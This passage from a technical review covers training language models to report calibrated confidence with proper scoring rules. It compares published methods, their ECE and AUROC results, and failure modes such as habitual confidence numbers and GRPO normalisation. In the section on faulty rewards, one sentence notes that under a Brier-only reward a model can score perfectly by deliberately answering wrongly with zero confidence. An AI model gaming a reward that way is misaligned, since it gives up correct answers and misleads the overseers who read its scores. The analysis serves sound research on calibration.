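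Bani-Harouni and colleagues had already protected the answers in this way in *Rewarding Doubt*. Their model first answers a question. The training procedure then treats that answer as fixed text and rewards only the tokens of the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives q, which they clip to between 0.001 and 0.999. The reward is the log score with its sign reversed, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. (Their printed formula for wrong answers still takes the logarithm of zero at full confidence. The figures below follow their description in words, which clips both ends.)

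They describe choosing a confidence level as placing a bet. The stake is the difference between the rewards for a right answer and a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

At a confidence of 5, the reward is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Below 5, the rewards for right and wrong answers swap, so the model gets a higher reward if its answer is wrong. Raising the confidence from 9 to 10 adds 0.03 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 1.33 if it is wrong.

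The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. A probe trained on the model's internal activity had a slightly lower ECE, 0.019, but a lower AUROC, 0.82. Another baseline, which measured how much ten sampled answers agreed, reached an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.82, but it required generating all ten answers.

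The gains were less even on other models. ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.53 to 0.15 on Qwen-2.5-3B, from 0.36 to 0.13 on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.32 to 0.09 on Gemma-2-9B. The probe had the lower ECE on all four. After training on questions with several right answers, ECE on that task fell from 0.53 to 0.08 in one table and to 0.11 in another.

Tests on unfamiliar subjects gave mixed results. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training on trivia cut the model's ECE from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.28 before training and 0.29 after, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The model's confidence on CommonsenseQA therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, but still did not match how often the model was right.

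Answer accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training. Fixing the answers removes any reward for changing them, but accuracy can still change because the same parameters produce the answer and the confidence. On the four other models, accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +1.4 percentage points. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results on models above 9 billion parameters, which they lacked the computing power to test.

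### A Brier score averaged over possible confidences

Reinforcement learning samples one confidence at a time and rewards it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the sampling. After the model has answered, they read off the probability it gives to each number it could write next as its confidence. Let m(i) be the probability of writing the number i on a scale from 0 to N, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1. The loss is

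the sum over i from 0 to N of m(i) × (i/N − y)².

This is the average Brier score over all the confidences the model might state. For example, on a scale of 0 to 100, a model might have a 60% chance of writing 90 and a 40% chance of writing 50. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.586. If it is right, the loss is 0.106.

They prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the success probability p. The Brier identity gives this loss as p(1 − p) plus the average of (i/N − p)², weighted by m(i). Putting probability on any number but the closest raises that average. If two numbers are equally close, the model can use either. With p = 0.667, the best report on the 0–100 scale is 67 every time.

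An alternative is to train the model by ordinary next-token prediction to write "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones. If an answer had probability p of being right, the optimal model would write "100%" with probability p instead of reporting p itself. A user who always took the most likely number would see 100% whenever p was above one half.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, using one answer per question. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets.

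| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before and after | Average ECE on all five datasets, before and after | HotpotQA accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.11 | 36.2%, 33.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.19 | 31.6%, 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.38, 0.29 | 29.0%, 28.6% |

An ECE of 0.42 is poor by any standard, so the theorem clearly does not guarantee a good result on every model. Nor did the answers always survive intact. Llama lost 3 percentage points of accuracy on HotpotQA and more than 4 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need unstated reasoning steps. (Ministral gained 5 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.)

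Calibration also depended on the training questions. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.04 when Li and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, but 0.23 when they trained it on school mathematics.

The method takes little compute. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. Each of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' runs took seven days on one, but the two projects used different data and set-ups. Developers can also use the method to get confidences for a model they cannot train. Li and colleagues trained Llama to judge answers from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Llama's confidences had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for those that GPT-4o stated itself.

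### Scoring whole paragraphs

In an earlier project, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a proper score to longer texts. They trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that express confidence, for example by giving one diagnosis a 60% chance and naming two others as possibilities. A paragraph has no single q to score, so they scored its effect on a reader. The reader sees the paragraph, gets a related question and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The paragraph's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer.

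A confident false statement scores badly under this reward because it leads the reader to put almost no probability on the truth. A vague paragraph also scores low because it leaves the reader unsure. The writer does best when the reader's forecast matches the true probabilities.

Band and colleagues trained Llama in two steps. First, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic from the original model, had another model summarize them and give each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared, and trained Llama to imitate these summaries. Then they used reinforcement learning on the log reward. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive for this step, so they used two smaller trained models instead. One listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each answer a probability.

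Readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from paragraphs by a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The model also attached reasonably calibrated confidences to individual claims in biographies, a task it was not trained on.

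Two features of the evaluation limit what we can conclude from it. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which real users will not do. They also reported ECE instead of the log score, because readers sometimes gave the correct answer a probability of zero, which would have made the average log score infinite.

Most later projects went back to having the model give a short answer and a single number for its confidence. According to Damani and colleagues, SaySelf, another 2024 method, used the Brier score as a reward, and *Rewarding Doubt* later used the clipped log score. RLCR then added a reward for correctness.

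### Several answers, each with its own confidence

A model trained to give one answer and one confidence may give inconsistent confidences when asked the same question repeatedly. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, but by less than the totals of the model trained only for correctness.

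Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR so that the model considers several answers in one response and gives each its own confidence. With K answers, the reward is

the number of right answers − (1/K) × the sum over the K answers of (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

Each confidence gets its own Brier score, so the model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that each answer is right. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model sampled three times. DDXPlus contains medical diagnosis questions that can have several accepted answers, the HotpotQA questions lack one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, and MBPP consists of short programming tasks.

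| Measure (single-answer RLCR, then three-answer RLCR) | DDXPlus | HotpotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in a set of three | 0.65, 0.77 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.89, 1.38 |
| Accuracy of one chosen answer | 55%, 43% | 17%, 19% | 27%, 48% |
| ECE of that answer | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.13, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.37 |
| Tokens for three answers | 1,378, 510 | 1,782, 622 | 518, 251 |

The three-answer model found more right answers with fewer than half the tokens. On DDXPlus, however, its first answer was much less accurate than the single-answer model's. This may be partly because the reward is the same whether the best answer comes first, second or third.

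Calibration improved on programming and was excellent on diagnosis, but became much worse on HotpotQA. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right. The three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, so the confidences should have added up to about 0.27 on average. A lower total would have earned a better reward, but the model did not learn to give one during training.

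### When does training need reinforcement learning?

If the developer knows the right answer and the model chooses from a short list, reinforcement learning on a proper score has the same optimum as minimizing the score directly, but with more noise. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, set out the argument for a model that routes legal documents to departments. Suppose that the model gives option a the probability u(a), and that c(a) is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Reinforcement learning samples an option and pays a reward of c(a) − u(a). Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the average update is

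the sum of u(a) × (c(a) − u(a)) × ∇ln u(a)

= the sum of (c(a) − u(a)) × ∇u(a)

= −½ × ∇(the sum of (u(a) − c(a))²).

The first step holds because u(a) × ∇ln u(a) equals ∇u(a). The last line is half the negative gradient of the Brier score, summed over the options. Direct training can compute that gradient exactly, while reinforcement learning estimates it from samples.

For example, suppose there are two options, and a model computes its probability for the right one by passing a number z through a sigmoid. That probability is currently 0.7. In reinforcement learning, the update to z is proportional to 0.09 if the model samples the right option and to 0.21 if it samples the wrong one. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 0.126, which is what direct training gives every time.

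The same reasoning applies to a written confidence. Once a program has checked the model's answer, the developer can compute the Brier score for every confidence from 0 to 100. The ConfTuner loss uses these scores to calculate the average penalty that reinforcement learning would estimate by sampling one number at a time.

Reinforcement learning is still useful when the developer sees only the result of the option chosen. In the example from Antunes and colleagues, sending a document to one department shows whether that choice was right but, if it was wrong, doesn't show which department was correct. Reinforcement learning is also useful when training has to improve the reasoning before the answer, as in RLCR, because nobody can add up the score over every possible chain of reasoning.

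Two methods with the same optimum may not get equally close to it, and the experimental comparisons are imperfect. When Damani and colleagues kept the answers fixed and used reinforcement learning to train only the analysis and confidence, ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on unfamiliar datasets. Their supervised classifier, trained on the log score, had almost the same ECE (0.07 and 0.24) and a better AUROC on HotpotQA (0.66 against 0.53). On this evidence, reinforcement learning had no advantage until it also trained the answers.

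*Rewarding Doubt* used reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.11 on MedQA, compared with 0.21 for the supervised probe. The probe could only read the model's internal activity, while reinforcement learning could change it. Some of the advantage may come from changing the model, which supervised training can do too. Li and colleagues used supervised training both with and without changing the model. A linear layer on top of an unchanged Llama had an average ECE of 0.13 at best, and training Llama itself brought it down to 0.11.

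## Does it matter which proper rule is used?

Every strictly proper rule would lead a model to the same reports if the model could state any confidence on any question and trained on unlimited data until its score stopped improving. Real training uses a few thousand questions, stops early and adjusts a network that cannot represent every pattern, so the choice of rule can change the resulting model. Experiments so far suggest that the change is small unless the rule is unusual.

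### How the same optimum can give different models

Suppose a model answers three equally common kinds of question, with success probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.98, but can tell only two groups apart. It then has to give two of the kinds the same confidence. Under any proper rule, the best shared confidence is the average of their success probabilities, because the expected score of a fixed confidence is linear in the success probability. But which two kinds are best to merge depends on the rule. The table shows how much merging adds to the total expected score for one question of each kind.

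| Kinds merged | Reports on the three kinds | Added Brier score | Added log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 and 0.98 | 0.6, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.016 | 0.095 |

Training on the Brier score would merge the top two kinds, which would mislead only users who act at thresholds between 0.8 and 0.98. Training on the log score would merge the bottom two, which would mislead only users who act at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8. Both models would be perfectly calibrated.

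Short training has a similar effect, because errors shrink slowly at confidences where the rule puts little weight on users' thresholds. Beta(8,8), the beta-family rule with α = β = 8, puts about 1,300 times as much weight at 0.5 as at 0.1, so it would barely correct a model that overstates small probabilities.

With limited data, chance matters too. If an event with a 2% chance happens, an honest report adds 3.9 to the total log score and 0.96 to the total Brier score. One surprise can therefore move a log-trained model further than a Brier-trained one, even though the report was right.

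The log score penalizes overstating a high probability more than understating it by the same amount, while the Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

### Five rules on one forecasting task

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using a different proper rule as the reward each time. The rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores, Beta(8,8), and Beta(2,8), which puts most of its weight on low thresholds.

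Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, covering subjects from politics to sport. One asked whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model received summaries of news published up to a cutoff date, reasoned, and gave a probability. The outcome was determined from later news. Each model trained for 200 steps, with eight sampled responses to each question, and the reward depended only on the final probability and the outcome. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have distorted the incentive to be honest.

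They then sampled five forecasts for every test question and scored all of them. The log scores below are losses, so lower is better.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
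| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always stating 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, and training on any of the five rules lowered that score. Training on the Brier score lowered it by 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031.

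The differences between the rules are much smaller than the improvement from training. Training on a rule gave the best score on that rule only for the Brier and log rules. The Brier-trained model also had the best discrimination, and the log-trained model had the lowest ECE. The spherical-trained and Beta(2,8)-trained models each came third on the rule they were trained on, behind the log-trained and Brier-trained models. The Beta(8,8)-trained model had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five models.

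The Beta(8,8)-trained model also did worse than the untrained model on the Beta(2,8) score, which represents users who act at low probabilities. One would expect this from a rule that puts almost no weight at 0.1, especially when most of the events in the question set do not happen.

The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so chance could have affected the results considerably. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the log and Brier training three times each. The log-trained models' Brier scores ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670, and the Brier-trained models' from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The table's results for the spherical score and Beta(2,8) both fall within the Brier-trained range, so only Beta(8,8) clearly differs. Both rules had a mean AUROC of 0.7395 in the repeated runs, so the Brier-trained models' advantage in discrimination disappeared. The log-trained models still had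 the lower mean ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, although one of them had a higher ECE than the best Brier-trained model.

Even the ranking of the rules depends on the number of forecasts per question. With a single forecast, the Beta(2,8)-trained model had the best Brier score, at 0.1653, and the log-trained model came fourth. With the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model was best again.

The scoring rule was not the only difference between the runs. The longest responses were about seven times as long as the shortest, so runs with the same number of training steps used different amounts of computation. All five rules shared the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others. The log reward differed slightly from the log score because Turtel and colleagues clipped reports to between 0.001 and 0.999. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose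 software built the questions. The company has an interest in showing that training on such questions works, but less obviously in which rule performs best.

### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have similar Brier scores but make different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues separated these errors with a method that two of them, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, developed with others in 2021. It divides a difference in expected Brier score into three parts: bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is variation in the forecasts that follows the outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation.

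For example, a forecaster who adds 0.1 to every probability is biased, and one who gives the same question 0.3 on one attempt and 0.5 on the next is noisy. A forecaster who always states the overall frequency is neither, but provides no information about individual events.

The method assumes that each forecast reflects a normally distributed hidden quantity, then estimates the three parts from the forecasts and outcomes. The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the part got worse.

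| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Reducing bias contributed the most, or tied for the most, under every rule. Log and Brier training gave nearly equal total improvements, but log training also made the model more consistent, while Brier training made its forecasts more informative.

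This contrast replicated better than the overall scores did. Across the three repeated runs, the Brier-trained models again had more information and more noise than the log-trained ones, and each difference had a probability above 99.9% under the statistical model. That figure applies to one base model and one set of questions, so the two rules may not have these effects elsewhere.

The split matters because averaging several forecasts removes noise but not a bias that the forecasts share. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026, as expected if the log-trained model had less noise to remove. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a low-noise model suits people who act on single forecasts, and that extra information is most useful for ranking cases. They also suggest combining models trained on different rules,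 since the models' errors may partly cancel, but did not test this.

### Rules that lean toward over- or underconfidence

Some rules penalize overstatement more than understatement of the same size, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues arranged a series of rewards on this basis and used them to train small models to answer questions and state their confidence. From the most lenient toward overconfidence to the most severe, the order is:

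- correctness reward only
- Overconfidence-k, with larger k more lenient
- the correctness reward minus the Brier score
- Underconfidence-k, with larger k more severe
- the Brier–log hybrid

The correctness reward ignores confidence, but it is at the lenient end because it is the limit of Overconfidence-k as k grows.

Overconfidence-k pays

((k + 1) ln(kq + 1) − kq)/N for a right answer

(ln(kq + 1) − kq)/N for a wrong one,

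where N = (k + 1) ln(k + 1) − k. The Brier–log hybrid pays q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.51 under Overconfidence-4, 0.81 under the Brier-based reward and 1.40 under the hybrid.

Even under a severe rule, a model that is unsure of p does best to report its mean estimate rather than understate it. If p is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, the best report is 0.8 under every strictly proper rule. The asymmetry matters when a model cannot control its reports precisely. Suppose that p is 0.8 and each report lands 0.1 above or below the intended value, with equal probability. Under the Brier-based reward, the best value to aim for is still 0.8. Under the hybrid, it is about 0.76, because a report that is too high loses more expected reward than one that is too low by the same amount.

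The table shows average confidence minus accuracy after training, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. "Reduced HotpotQA" is HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed from each question, and Big-Math and DeepMath are sets of math problems.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B, Big-Math | Qwen2.5-3B, DeepMath | Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B, reduced HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, reduced HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, DeepMath |
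|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 31.7 | 56.8 | 33.5 | 54.7 | 37.7 | 45.4 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18.3 | 8.2 | 33.1 | 22.9 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 13.2 | 1.3 | 21.0 | 18.6 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 1.5 | −3.0 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier-based | 2.4 | −0.8 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 15.2 | 6.4 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 34.7 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4.2 | −3.6 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 7.3 |
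| Brier–log hybrid | 0.5 | −2.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 17.7 | 6.1 |

Training on correctness alone gave the most overconfidence in every column, and Overconfidence-1000 usually gave the second most. Tan and colleagues name one exception to the expected trend, Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where Underconfidence-1 left the model overconfident by almost 35 points. They attribute the exception to a high rate of responses in an invalid format.

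Smaller reversals also occurred on reduced HotpotQA, where the hybrid left Qwen3-4B more overconfident than the Brier-based reward did, and Overconfidence-4 left Qwen2.5-3B less overconfident than any of the supposedly more severe rules did. The order of severity predicts the effects of large changes in the rule fairly well, but not the effects of small ones.

A severe rule does not guarantee cautious reports either. On ordinary HotpotQA, even the hybrid left the model overconfident by 11 points. The training questions ranged from easy to hard, while the test questions were all hard, which probably explains part of the overconfidence. Severity can also reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B answered 26% of questions correctly after training on the hybrid and 41% after training on the Brier-based reward.

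### Rules that reward gathering information

So far, the forecaster's information has been fixed. A forecaster who can gather more evidence, for example by running a search or a survey, will weigh the time or money this takes against the expected improvement in the score. Every strictly proper rule rewards honest reporting of what the forecaster learns, but some give a stronger incentive to gather evidence.

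Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study this with a coin whose chance of heads, p, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster may flip the coin any number of times, at a cost of c per flip, and then states the probability that the next flip will be heads. After n flips with k heads, the honest report is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

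One more flip improves the expected score by about p(1 − p)w(p)/(2n²), where w(p) is the weight that the rule puts on users with threshold p. The forecaster stops when this falls below c, which happens after roughly

√(p(1 − p)w(p)/(2c))

flips. A rule therefore buys more evidence at probabilities where its weight is high. For small costs, the average error of the final report is proportional to the fourth root of c times an index:

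the integral from 0 to 1 of (x(1 − x)/w(x))^(1/4).

Multiplying a rule by ten would make any evidence more worthwhile to gather, so Neyman and colleagues first put the rules on a common scale. A forecaster who knows p exactly scores 1 on average, and one who never flips the coin scores 0. On this scale, the index is about 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score, 0.296 for the spherical score and 0.253 for the best possible rule. The log score leads to errors about 7% smaller than the Brier score does, and only about 3% larger than the minimum.

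The differences can be much larger when the reward has fixed limits and the forecaster's only choice is whether to gather evidence. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best rule in this case is V-shaped, meaning that the expected reward for an honest report, plotted against the probability, forms a V with its lowest point at the forecaster's initial belief.

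Suppose the forecaster initially gives an event a probability of 0.5, and research will change this to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chances. Payments must stay between 0 and 1. The V-shaped rule pays 1 if the report and the outcome are on the same side of 0.5, 0 if they are on opposite sides, and 0.5 if the report is exactly 0.5. Research raises the expected payment from 0.5 to 0.6, because the forecaster then picks the right side 60% of the time.

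Under a Brier reward of 1 − (q − y)², the expected payment is 0.75 without research and 0.76 with it. Research therefore raises the expected payment by 0.10 under the V-shaped rule and by 0.01 under the Brier reward. If research costs 0.05, it is worthwhile only under the V-shaped rule.

But the V-shaped rule, like the loss of a single user, is proper without being strictly proper. It gives the same reward for a report of 0.6 as for one of 0.99. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of any strictly proper rule makes the whole rule strictly proper. With nine parts of the V-shaped rule to one part of the Brier reward, only an honest report is optimal, and the gain from research is still 0.091. The incentive to be exactly honest is weak, though, because reporting 0.99 instead of an honest 0.6 would lower the expected reward by only 0.015.

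The designer also has to know the initial belief. If it is 0.3 and research would change it to 0.2 or 0.4, a V centred on 0.5 gives no incentive to do the research, because both possible reports are on the same side of 0.5. The research still raises the expected Brier reward by 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that if the best rule for a situation gives a gain of g, the Brier reward gives at least g². No bounded rule chosen without knowing the initial belief can guarantee more than 32g².

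A related rule lets the forecaster say "don't know". Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, consider a yes-or-no question on which effort costs c and reveals the answer with probability r. For effort to be worthwhile, the maximum payment must be at least 2c/r. The rule pays that amount for a right answer, half of it for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. If effort costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time, the payments are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Effort then earns 0.3 on average, or 0.2 after its cost, the same as saying "don't know" without trying.

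These results apply to a language model only if its reward penalizes effort. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the reward did not penalize longer reasoning, so the theory does not predict which rule would produce the longest responses. The theory becomes relevant when a developer penalizes an agent for searches, tool calls or tokens.

### Choosing a rule for particular decisions

A developer who knows how people will use the confidences can work out which thresholds matter. Suppose users publish an answer unchecked only if its confidence is above a threshold of 0.9 or higher. The Brier score puts 10% of its weight on thresholds above 0.9. Underconfidence-4 puts 21% there. It also puts about half as much weight as the Brier score near zero, so it still corrects errors at low confidence.

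The results for Beta(8,8) are evidence against concentrating a rule almost entirely on the important thresholds. Training with that rule gave a worse result than training with the log or Brier score, even when the result was measured by Beta(8,8) itself. A model passes through many wrong confidences during training, and a rule that puts almost no weight on most of them does little to correct them. A rule with substantial weight everywhere and somewhat more at the important thresholds is safer.

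If the thresholds are unknown or vary widely, the evidence gives little reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score on accuracy alone. The log score has a modest advantage when very small probabilities matter or when gathering evidence takes a lot of effort or money. The Brier score has a modest advantage when a few incorrectly recorded outcomes could dominate training. If overconfident errors are the main worry, a rule that penalizes them more heavily is worth trying, but the developer should measure both accuracy and overconfidence afterwards, because neither can be reliably predicted from the choice of rule.

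## Why can a model trained on a proper score still state poor confidences?

A proper score guarantees only that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability of the recorded outcome. Training may never find that report, or the optimiser may distort the reward before it reaches the model's parameters. The recorded outcome may also be wrong, or may measure something other than what users have in mind. None of these problems comes from the scoring rule, so switching from the Brier score to the log score would seldom help. Some rewards are faulty, however. Under the Brier score alone, for example, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence.

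### Habitual numbers

Before any confidence training, models tend to state the same few numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer each of a large set of mathematics problems ten times. All three mostly stated a handful of high values, even when the answer was wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5.

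Reinforcement learning can reward a stated confidence only if the model writes it. Suppose an answer has a 0.4 probability of being correct, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.4 in the other 1%. In a group of eight responses, there is a 92% chance that all eight give 0.95, so training usually has no other confidence to compare it with.

Even the average update is small. If the model writes number i with probability π(i), the gradient for the logit that controls π(i) (the internal value from which the model computes that probability) is

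π(i) × (expected reward for i − average expected reward).

In the example, stating 0.4 gives an expected Brier score 0.30 better than stating 0.95, but the gradient toward 0.4 is only 0.003. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.076. The ConfTuner loss supplies the missing comparisons, but its gradient still contains the factor π(i).

Wang and colleagues also give a lower bound on what this habit costs. Let m be the probability that the stated confidence is within a distance δ of p. Then

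expected Brier score ≥ p(1 − p) + δ²(1 − m).

This follows from the Brier identity, because the other reports are at least δ away from p and each adds at least δ² to the expected penalty. If p is 0.4 and the model states 0.8 or more in 95% of its responses, the excess penalty is at least 0.16 × 0.95, or 0.152, on top of the unavoidable 0.24. The bound gives the minimum excess penalty for concentrated reports, but experiments are needed to determine whether training removes the concentration.

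In one experiment with RLCR, the reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell during training, but the model still tried only a few different confidence values on each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers also claim that discrimination failed to improve, but this is less well supported. AUROC stayed flat during training, but on the eight mathematics tests it averaged 0.82 for the trained model and 0.72 for the original.

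Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of imitation training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the average over all 50 is 0.6. Since 61% of these targets are 0 or 1, they then draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to write the target after every answer, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right.

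Imitation can change a habit faster because its gradient toward a target number is 1 − π(i), which is 0.99 for a number that the model writes 1% of the time. But imitation alone does not teach the model to state p. In the example, a model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would learn to write 0.8 in 60% of cases and 0.3 in the rest, so the later training on a proper score still matters.

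Starting from CalibSFT lowered RLCR's average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. AUROC rose by 0.04 and 0.02, respectively. Four other confidence-training methods also improved on ECE, Brier score and AUROC when they started from CalibSFT, and average accuracy rose slightly. The wider range of numbers may not explain the whole gain, because the extra stage also teaches the model success rates measured over 50 attempts. ECE was still 0.18 on unfamiliar subjects, so much of the error there must have other causes.

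### When the optimiser changes the incentive

Ye and colleagues showed that dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, distorts the Brier score's incentive for forecasts. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found the same kind of distortion with the log score and showed that it can push reported confidences to the extremes.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group of four forecasts contains two of 0.7 and two of 0.9. All four are scored on the same outcome, and each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome.

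| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Advantage of 0.9, after subtracting the group's average | 0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
| Advantage of 0.9, after also dividing by the standard deviation | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

Subtracting the average score gives 0.9 a negative expected advantage, so training makes it less likely, as it should. Also dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, and because the gain is more common, training makes 0.9 more likely. The same would happen with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99. When a group contains two equally common numbers, training favors the higher one whenever the event is more likely than not, as it does under absolute error.

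Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate advantage for large groups, in which the part for "happened" is divided by σ₁ and the part for "did not happen" by σ₀. Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards under each outcome, 0.126 and 0.549 in the example. When the reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two standard deviations are similar and the distortion is slight. As reports gather above 0.5, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁ and the distortion grows.

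They first tested this with a minimal model that picks one of 99 probabilities for each of 20 kinds of event. Standard GRPO drove the model's reports to the lowest or highest probability and gave an ECE of 0.239. Without the division by the spread, ECE was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. On genes it had not seen, ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, although accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was almost the same (67% and 68%). PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning methods that do not divide by the spread, did about as well as GRPO without the division.

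The figure of 0.292 is for standard GRPO at the end of training. Its reward on validation questions had begun to fall early in training, so stopping then would have produced a better model. Dropping the division is a more reliable fix than stopping early, and it has no downside.

The distortion is clearest for forecasts, but it can also affect quiz questions, because responses that all give the same answer also share one outcome. Wang and colleagues keep the division in the GRPO formula they describe, so this step may have contributed to the overconfidence in their experiments.

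Many training set-ups also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which helps to preserve its other abilities. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's output probabilities and the original's. For a fixed answer scored by the Brier rule, the best probability of writing q is then proportional to

π₀(q) × exp(−(q − p)²/β),

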